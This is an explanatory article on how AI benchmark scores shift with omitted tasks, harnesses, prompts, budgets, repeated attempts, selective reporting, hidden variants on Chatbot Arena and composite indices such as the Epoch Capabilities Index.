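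Epoch AI has checked how leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks affects scores. In the worst case, a model that failed only those 16 would score 100% instead of 96.8%. But SWE-bench's developers have repaired many installations for their own leaderboard, so it has results for the tasks that Epoch AI can't run. Runs on that leaderboard have solved 11 of the 16, though no single run necessarily solved all 11. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% there on all 500 tasks, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16.

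The second result is more informative. For the two scores to be so close, GPT-5 Mini must have solved about 10 of the 16 tasks, or 63%, nearly the same as its success rate on the rest. The count of 11 out of 16 shows only that most of the tasks can be solved. It combines the successes of many models, so it is closer to a pass@k than to a pass@1, and showing whether the 16 are unusually hard would require the same count for the other 484 tasks. If 95% of those had been solved by at least one run, the 16 would look harder than average.

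For GPT-5 Mini, these effects are small compared with other differences between testers. OpenAI reported a score of 71.0% on 477 tasks, 11 points above the leaderboard's figure. Even if the model had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full benchmark would have been 67.7%, so at least 7.8 of the 11 points must come from something else, such as the harness or the amount of reasoning.

For a stronger model, the same few tasks can matter more. Suppose a model solves 97% of Epoch AI's 484 tasks but, of the 16 omitted tasks, only the 11 that at least one earlier run had solved. Its full score would be 96.1%, so the omission would add 0.9 points. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking by the independent testing company Vals AI, the top three models in September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% in the same harness. First and third place are only 0.8 points apart, or four tasks out of 500,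 so comparing models this close requires results on exactly the same tasks. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum.

### The two scores of o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while most rival models solved around 2%. The following April, Epoch AI tested o3 itself and got about 10%. Crouse (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's o3* that the test had changed in between, and so had the model, since OpenAI's first result came from a pre-release version.

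Epoch AI suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, let the model use more computing power on each problem, or tested it on a different set of problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from the February 2025 version.

If the 290 problems include the original 180, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 successes. If nothing else had changed, o3 would have solved the same 45 again and scored at least 15.5% (45 of 290), even if it had failed the other 110. Epoch AI had also set aside ten problems to publish as examples. If all ten were among the 45, the minimum falls to 12.1% (35 of 290). Epoch AI's 10% means only 29 successes.

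These two results are not enough to determine how much of the gap the problems explain, because only two of the four combinations of test conditions and problem set have a published score. The limits in the table again assume that the 290 problems include the 180.

| Test conditions | On the 180 problems | On the 290 problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, December 2024 | about 25% | unknown, at least 15.5% |
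| Epoch AI's, April 2025 | unknown, at most 16% | about 10% |

If the 110 other problems were as hard as the first 180, the entire 15-point gap comes from the harness, the computing power and the model version. If o3 couldn't solve any of the 110, including them lowered its score by 9.5 points under OpenAI's conditions, or by 6 under Epoch AI's. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities. The 110 could also have been easier, in which case the other differences lowered the score by more than 15 points.

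Epoch AI could narrow this down without a new run by counting how many of the original 180 problems o3 solved in Epoch's own run. That count would fill in the lower left of the table and separate the effect of the problems from everything else. Separating the effects of the harness, the computing power and the model version would take new runs that change one of them at a time.

OpenAI later reported in its GPT-5 announcement that o3 scored 15.8% with a Python tool, far below the figure from December. This is close to the 15.5% that o3 would have scored if only the problems had changed and it had failed every new one, but the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI did not give the number of problems in the announcement, and the model was probably the released version rather than the one tested in December.

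The original 25% score also raised a suspicion of contamination, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them. If it did, that training would be another contributor to the 15-point gap.

### Questions without images

About 14% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam come with an image, so testers of language models that accept only text report a score on the text-only questions. They often use the same subset for models that can read images, so that all models are compared on the same questions. The 33% that Zhai and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2 before their repairs is a text-only score. The model's score on the full exam could be anywhere from 28% to 42%, depending on how many image questions it got right.

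The questions with images may be harder, because a model must read a diagram correctly before it can reason about it. But the exam's builders screened text questions with six models and image questions with only four, so the text questions had to pass a stricter filter. Only running a model that can read images on the full exam would show whether it scores higher or lower there than on the text-only part.

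If a model that can't read images solves 33% of the text questions, it solves about 28% of the full exam, plus any image questions it guesses correctly. Counting the missing tasks as failures is reasonable here, because a user with a question about a diagram can't get an answer from a text-only model. It wasn't reasonable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a failed installation on Anthropic's computers had nothing to do with the model. The text-only score is still the better guide for comparing how well two models reason about written questions.

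### Problems from chosen months

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, collects problems from online coding contests and records when each one was published. Testers can then guard against contamination by counting only the problems published after a model's training data ends. The older problems are likely to be easier for the model because it may have seen their solutions. Leaving them out lowers the score and makes it a better measure of the model's ability to solve new problems.

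The choice of dates still affects the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 65.9% for its model R1 on problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and later reported 63.5% for the same model on problems from August 2024 to May 2025. If the added months supplied a third of the problems in the longer window, R1 solved only about 59% of the new ones. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the model can't have been trained on contest problems from February or later. Some of the earlier problems may have leaked into its training, or the later contests may have been harder. Two scores for one model can't distinguish between these explanations. If a second model with a later training cutoff scored as well on the added months as on the earlier ones, harder contests would be a less likely explanation.

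Date windows also give a tester many subsets to choose from. A year of problems contains 78 windows of one or more consecutive months, and a model will score higher in some than in others, if only by chance. Fixing the window before seeing any results prevents the tester from picking the most flattering one. For example, the window could start in the month after the latest training cutoff among the models compared.

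## Prompts, harnesses, budgets and repeated attempts

A tester who runs every task still has to choose a prompt, a harness, a budget and a number of attempts. Together, these choices can change a model's score on the same tasks by more than 20 points. If the tester tries several combinations and reports the best score, part of the gain comes from luck.

### One model, several scores

Settings tend to matter least when a model only has to answer questions. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and use default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. At that level, 198 questions give a standard error of about 3 points, and runs with identical settings varied about as much, so chance may explain the whole range.

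How testers access a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Several companies host copies of the same open models, and Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, rejected requests or returned nothing. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between two ways of sending requests.

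Harnesses greatly affect scores on tasks where the model has to act. DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for R1-0528, an updated version of R1, in a harness called Agentless. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% for the same model with their own harness. They noticed that some models often fail to call the tools a harness provides and so fail the task, and that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in a fuller one with editing tools.

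Changing the harness can also change how models rank. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in a harness that offers only a command line and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1% and overtook mini. The two models were less than 1.5 points apart in each harness, so the change in ranking could be noise, but their gains of about 12 and 15 points are much too large to be noise.

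Controlled experiments mostly find smaller effects than the published scores suggest. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites differences of 20 points or more between harnesses that run Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 similar tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. Only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

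*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models in three harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed, to see how much of the difference between harnesses is run-to-run variation. Where there were enough tasks to tell, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The average difference between Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent was within 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues had earlier found that the scores of ten identical runs can span 6 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, so two such runs would differ by 3 points or more over a quarter of the time.

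These findings are compatible. The range on a leaderboard with many harnesses is the gap between the best and the worst, often from a single run each, so it will exceed the typical difference between two good harnesses. The effect of the harness also depends on the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models, and the harness nanobot trailed the best one by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

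Two harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). In Golev's experiment, tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses. Budgets also affect scores, because a model that reaches its limit has to stop. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI allowed it 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% when it allowed 1 million. The gain was about 12 problems, but the lower limit had cut the model off on only about 9, so at least part of the gain must have another cause, such as random variation.

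Testers sometimes change several settings at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each change affected the scores. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. It describes the improvement in scores as significant but doesn't give a figure for the total or for each change. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Without those steps, a reader comparing a model tested in January with one tested in March could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for a difference between the models.

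### The best of ten configurations

A tester who tries ten configurations and reports the best will usually report too high a score, even if all ten are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 60% and the tester runs each on its own random draw of 100 tasks. The standard error is 4.9 points, so some configurations will score above 60% by luck and others below. For m configurations with true score p on n tasks each, the expected best score is approximately

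p + a × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where a is the expected largest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The expected best of ten is therefore 60 + 1.54 × 4.9, or about 67.5%.

| Configurations tried | Expected best on 100 tasks | Expected best on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 61.2% |
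| 10 | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 65.5% |

Most of the gain from reporting the best score across several configurations comes from the first few, and it grows slowly as more are tried. Developers who privately test many variants of a model and publish the best one benefit in the same way.

In practice, testers run all ten configurations on the same tasks, which makes the gain smaller. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, so only variation between the configurations contributes to the gain. If each configuration solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, that variation has a standard deviation of 3.9 points instead of 4.9, and the expected best score falls to about 66%. If all ten always solve the same 60 tasks and never solve the other 40, every run scores exactly 60% and there is no gain.

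Configurations usually do differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Suppose the true scores vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each configuration is again tested on its own 100 tasks. The best observed score will average about 68.8%, but the true score of the configuration that achieved it will average only about 62.4%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent gain would disappear on new tasks because of regression to the mean, which also affects benchmarks built from models' failures.

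Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks removes only some of this excess. The prompt may suit these 100 tasks in particular, for instance because it mentions a kind of bug that happens to be common among them. Only a test on other tasks would reveal that.

### Prompt inflation

Text-embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers, so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings by comparing their lists. Many also take a short instruction that describes what the lists will be used for. MTEB, the standard benchmark for these models, uses one instruction per task and lets the model's developer supply it.

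In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested how representative published MTEB scores are, using six models and 11 datasets that cover search, classification, grouping and similarity of meaning. Three language models each wrote 15 instructions per dataset. Removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 instructions per dataset, averaging about eight words. In a manual check of 100, all were acceptable. They ran every model with every instruction and compared the results with the published score.

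For most of the models, the published scores tended to lie above the median score across the instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this prompt inflation. If developers had picked a plausible instruction at random, only about half the scores would be above the median. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that inflation requires no intent, since a developer may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

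Besides selection, there are two other possible explanations. Developers may have trained a model with the instruction they publish, or they may write better instructions than a language model does. In either case, someone who uses the published instruction for the same purpose would get the published performance. The score would still overstate what users get when they write their own instructions, which is the comparison Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had in mind.

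Some published scores were too low. The three BGE models use "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" as their default instruction for every dataset, including one for classifying tweets as positive or negative. Their published scores on that dataset and two others were near the bottom of the range, so the developers probably did not choose this instruction to raise scores.

The wording of an instruction can greatly change a model's score on a single dataset. In a test of detecting whether Amazon reviews describe something that didn't happen, the model KaLM scored 95.8% with its best instruction and 80.8% with its worst. Overall rankings are steadier. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave bge-large its best instructions and left the other five models with their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. But when they resampled the datasets and instructions to see how stable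 this was, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. Any of the six models could reach or come close to first place if it had its best instructions and the others had their worst. This is an upper limit on manipulation, since developers can't choose their rivals' instructions on MTEB.

This study tested only small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and only in English. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) found a similar oddity in a larger model, Octen-Embedding-8B, where an instruction made of random keystrokes gave one of the top results on a set of science questions. If a meaningless prompt can do this well, the best prompt on a benchmark may rank first by chance, and its advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

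### Why pass@k depends on the spread of difficulty

A tester can also raise a score by reporting pass@k instead of pass@1. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is therefore

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Two models with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k scores. If one model solves every task 20% of the time, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If another solves half the tasks 40% of the time and can't solve the rest, its average is also 20%, but its pass@10 is only 50%, because ten attempts are almost certainly enough for it to solve each task in the first half.

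Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula is therefore a mistake, because it would give 89% in both cases. Using each task's observed success rate is better but still wrong. If a model succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, this method gives the estimate 1 − (1 − c/m)^k, which Chen and colleagues showed to be biased. For a task with a true success rate of 20% and ten attempts, this estimate of pass@10 averages only 76%, while the correct value is 89%. The estimator given earlier, 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), avoids this bias. Each group of k attempts chosen from the m has probability (1 − p)^k of containing no success, so the expected share of groups without a success is exactly (1 − p)^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses this interpretation to derive the estimator's variance.

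For large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks. A model will almost certainly solve a task within 32 attempts whether its chance of success on each attempt is 25% or 75%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes using most of the attempts on tasks that a model seldom solves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the way pass@k grows with k to the number of tasks with success rates close to zero. On any one task, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially with k, but the average over the benchmark can shrink much more slowly because a few very hard tasks keep it high.

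According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), if the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) for small p, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α). When a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so its pass@1 is 50%, its pass@9 is 90% and its pass@99 is 99%.

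The best temperature also depends on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to succeed. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measures a question's difficulty as the number of attempts a model needs for a 63% chance of solving it. A question with a 40% success rate takes about 2 attempts, and one with a 1% success rate takes about 100. This number also varies with the temperature.

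Users benefit from repeated attempts only to the extent that they can identify the right answer. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on programming problems, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem and the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. A user without those tests could choose the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability, but this raised the score only to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain.

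Pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts, is a poor measure of ability when answers are easy to guess. On four-option questions, random guessing has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%.

A harness can also make several attempts internally and submit only one, as Brand and Denain point out. The result looks like a pass@1 score but takes as much compute as several attempts. Anthropic used such a method to get its higher score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. Such a score fairly measures the whole system if the harness chooses which attempt to submit without using the hidden tests, but comparing it with another model's single-attempt score is not a fair way to compare the models.

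### FrontierMath solved at least once

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows how far repeated attempts can raise a score on hard problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 problems with one attempt each, 39% with four, 45% with sixteen and 46% with 32. The model must have had almost no chance on roughly half the problems, because if it had solved every problem 29% of the time, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. All 1,000 attempts failed, which puts its average success rate on those ten below about 0.3%.

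Epoch AI then pooled every FrontierMath run it had. The 127 runs covered many models, harnesses and budgets, and together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The best single run solved 29%. Pooling in effect picks the best run separately for each problem, so it benefits more from luck than choosing the best configuration for the whole benchmark, and the result can be far higher than any system's score.

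The runs solved many of the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems had a solution in at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which alone solved 14 problems. It was the only system in the pool that could search the web, so those 14 may reflect a difference in tools more than in mathematical ability.

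The pooled figure is a rough guide to what models may soon solve reliably, because FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that models seldom guess correctly. When a later model scores higher, Epoch AI can check how many of the problems it solved are among the 165. If nearly all of them are, the model has become more reliable on problems already within reach, but if many aren't, it can do something that earlier models couldn't.

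Epoch AI guessed from the diminishing returns that even repeating all these runs endlessly would solve less than 70% of the problems. Some of the 125 unsolved problems may count as unsolved only because the answer key was wrong, given the errors that Epoch AI's 2026 review found.

### Measuring the most a model can do

Searching for the best configuration can overstate what an ordinary user will get, but some testers have good reason to do it. A safety evaluator may need to know whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, and a determined attacker will try many prompts, build a better harness and pay for more attempts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 57.6% in another, so an evaluator who used only the first would have badly underestimated the model.

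A single attempt can also understate what a model could do with feedback. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions by several models, and found that many solutions that pass the tests would not be merged. A human contributor would revise their work in response to such reviews, but the models had no chance to do so.

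Epoch AI similarly considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest systems can do. It warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes models hard to compare. In its own standard question-answering tests, Epoch keeps each model's default temperature and adds no general instructions. A fixed configuration may still suit one model better than another, but the tester can't adjust it to favour a result.

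For a best-effort test, pass@k may be the right measure. Someone who breaks into a computer knows at once that the attempt worked, so one success in ten attempts is enough. This holds only if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, and in real attacks they may alert the defenders. Time limits and defence settings in hacking tests also determine whether a score reflects what a determined attacker could do or only a casual one.

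The evaluator still has to account for luck in the best result. In the earlier example, the best of ten configurations scored 68.8% when its true score was 62.4%. If the evaluator's threshold for special precautions were 65%, the model would appear to have crossed it even though the configuration's true score was below it. Some evaluators may accept such false alarms for the sake of caution. But readers can't judge how far the figure errs on the side of caution without knowing how many configurations the evaluator tried.

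Tuning on separate tasks solves this problem without restricting the search. The evaluator divides the tasks into two groups before the first run, tries any number of prompts and harnesses on one group, and chooses the best configuration. They then run it once on the other group and report that score. Because the second group played no part in the choice, chance is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. With 100 tasks in each group, the reported score would average 62.4% in the example. Its standard error would still be about 4.9 points, which a larger second group would reduce.

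This works only if the two groups are separate. An evaluator who changes the prompt after seeing the second group's score and then reruns that group is tuning on it. Tasks from the same software project can also resemble each other, and nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. A prompt tuned on some Django tasks may do well on other Django tasks for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, so splitting the tasks by project gives a stricter test than splitting them at random.

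In one comparison, *Claw-SWE-Bench* used Meta-Harness, an automatic method that repeatedly revises a harness based on its results, with the same tasks for the revisions and the final score. The revised harness scored higher than the original with all three models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* acknowledges that the comparison with the other harnesses was unequal, because none of them had received feedback from those tasks.

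Apart from random error, an honest best-effort score is a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better configuration. Testing on a separate set of tasks removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the best of the configurations tried, but it provides no information about configurations nobody has tried. The search effort, including the number of configurations and the budget for each, is therefore part of the result. A low score after one afternoon with a standard harness is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after months of work by specialists.

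## Which benchmarks and results get published

Developers usually run many benchmarks on a finished model and then choose which results to announce. Omitting benchmarks affects an average in the same way as omitting tasks. Suppose a model leads a rival by an average of 4 points on ten benchmarks and trails it by an average of 4 points on ten others. The two models have the same average across all 20, but an announcement that covers only the first ten shows a 4-point lead, even though every score in it is correct.

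### What developers announced in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements mention 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were reported by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appear in a single release.

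These percentages give an obscure benchmark the same weight as a popular one, so they understate the overlap a reader notices. But even the most common benchmark, a set of school competition problems called AIME 2025, appears in only 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appears in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Two releases picked at random have a 22% chance of both reporting AIME 2025 and a 6% chance of both reporting the tenth most common benchmark.

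Developers also describe the same benchmark as measuring different things. Of the releases that report LiveCodeBench, 53.7% present it as a coding test. Others use it as evidence of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent.

Baack and colleagues read announcements but not model cards, the longer technical documents that often contain further results. A benchmark missing from their data may therefore have a published score elsewhere. They also could not see which tests developers ran without publishing the results. The 63.2% measures how little the announcements overlap, and it would be just as high if each developer had favoured different tests and published every result.

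Outside testers seldom report a second score for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a score.

### Ordinary reasons for leaving a benchmark out

Developers drop saturated benchmarks, on which all the leading models score close to the maximum. Leaving these out hardly affects a comparison. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were no more than about three years old. During the year, developers mentioned tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and tests of agents more often. Saturation could explain this shift, but so could a change in what the companies were selling.

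Products also have different uses, and a company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to announce coding results. Its announcement will leave out the model's weaknesses, whether or not anyone meant to hide them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the general capability of 179 models and used it to predict their scores on individual benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

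Some benchmarks can't be run on every model. MMMU, whose questions include images, is the second most popular benchmark among Western developers but the thirtieth among Chinese ones, perhaps because more of the Chinese models accept only text. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) points out that cost can also lead testers to skip a whole benchmark, not just some of its tasks.

None of these reasons explains every omission. For example, saturation can't explain why a developer dropped a benchmark it reported for its previous model if rivals still report scores well below the maximum.

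### Choosing datasets in forecasting research

Researchers who study time series, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity use, encountered the problem of selectively reported datasets before language models became popular. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrated it with a deliberately silly method that compares two series after discarding the first quarter of each. The method did not do well on the archive as a whole, but it beat the standard method on all twenty datasets in a hand-picked selection.

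In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) examined how many methods could benefit from a selective choice of datasets. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then looked for the selections of datasets that made each method look best.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
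| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a method counts as a possible winner if it comes first on at least one of these selections. The neural network Informer ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but it could come first on a well-chosen set of five.

These percentages are an upper limit because they show what a researcher who had all the results could do. They are not evidence that anyone did it. A small selection of datasets can also mislead by accident. Roque and colleagues found that the risk of naming the wrong method as best is about 40% lower when testing on six datasets instead of three.

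AI developers have many more benchmarks to choose from, but they probably have less room to mislead. Ho and colleagues could predict most scores fairly well from a single number per model, so a model that is weak on one benchmark tends to be weak on others. Choosing which benchmarks to report is therefore unlikely to make a weak model look like the best, but it can easily change which of two similarly capable models appears to lead.

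### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose which version of a model to enter in a ranking. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena under code names and could publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta in a separate ranking for images.

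To measure what a developer gains by this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated entering more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results. The gain is about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 variants in another.

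Arena's operators disputed much of this, replying that any developer may test several variants, that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena's operators run the site, and Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, which enters its own models there.

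Arena is right about the margins of error, but a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The formula for the best of several configurations then gives a score about 6 points too high on average for the higher-scoring of two identical copies, and about 22 points too high for the highest-scoring of 27.

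More votes reduce this gain. Arena estimates it at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Votes cast after the best variant is chosen don't have this bias, so they reduce the gain further. If Arena keeps the old votes in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point gain to 6.6.

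Real differences between variants can produce a larger and more lasting gain. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the winning variant and that variant is better in general. But the variant may only suit the tastes of people who vote on Arena, and new votes from the same people won't correct for that. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a version customised to please human judges. Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the site.

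According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, the announced scores did not all come from one model.

Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw variants. If a developer later releases one of these variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

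Outsiders seldom know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Yang and Chen therefore calculated how many hidden variants it would take before a published lead might be due to luck. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their benchmark scores. Of these, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested any hidden variants.

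The top model had one of the three significant leads, at 2.61 standard errors. In Yang and Chen's basic calculation, this lead would stay significant with up to about 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with the 27 that Meta tested on Arena. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to get the same tasks right, so their scores differ less by chance. Private testing could so overturn some of the few clear leads, but most neighbouring models on this leaderboard were too close to rank anyway.

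Even if every developer enters only one model, the top-scoring model has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that luck adds about 1.1 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified.

### How an index combines different benchmarks

Composite indices try to rank models that have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

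score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the available scores. Models that were not tested on the same benchmarks can be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

The following example has three models and three benchmarks, all with a slope of 1. Brackets mark scores that the developers know but have not published.

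| Model | Coding | Science | Mathematics | Average of published scores | Index from published scores | Index from all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 73% | 50% | 70% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (73%) | 50% | 27% | 38% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 88% | 73% | (12%) | 81% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With a slope of 1, C − D equals the logarithm of score / (1 − score). This is 2 for a score of 88%, 1 for 73%, 0 for 50% and −1 for 27%. Model A is therefore one unit ahead of B on both science and mathematics, and model C equals A on coding and science. If we set B's capability to 0, A and C both have a capability of 1. B and C have only science in common, but they can also be compared through A, which shares mathematics with B and coding with C.

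B's developer left out the score for coding, the easiest benchmark, so B's published scores average 38%, while its full set of scores averages 50%. The index adjusts for the difficulty of the remaining benchmarks, so it gives B the same capability with or without the coding score.

It fails for C, whose developer left out mathematics because the result was poor. From C's other scores, the index would predict 50% in mathematics, but the true score is 12%. With that score included, C's estimated capability would be the average of 2, 1 and −2, or about 0.3, which is well below A's instead of tied with it. A simple average of the published scores is even worse, since it puts C 11 points ahead of A.

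An index can therefore still be accurate when a score is missing because the test was easy or hard, since other models' results show its difficulty. It becomes inaccurate when a score is missing because the model did worse than its other results would suggest. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, relies on this distinction. It reports that 2.3% of attempts by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting failed for technical reasons. Counting them as wrong ranks that setting below the next-highest one, while an index that treats them as missing ranks it above. Treating them as missing is right as long as the failures are unrelated to how well the model would have answered.

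### How exposed real indices are

Developers have limited control over which scores enter Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 with scores from outside leaderboards and only 14 with scores reported by developers. Most of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU. If a developer withholds a poor result for a public model, Epoch AI can still run the same test. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores per model, but it takes the highest score across settings, so its scores partly reflect the luck of choosing the best of several runs.

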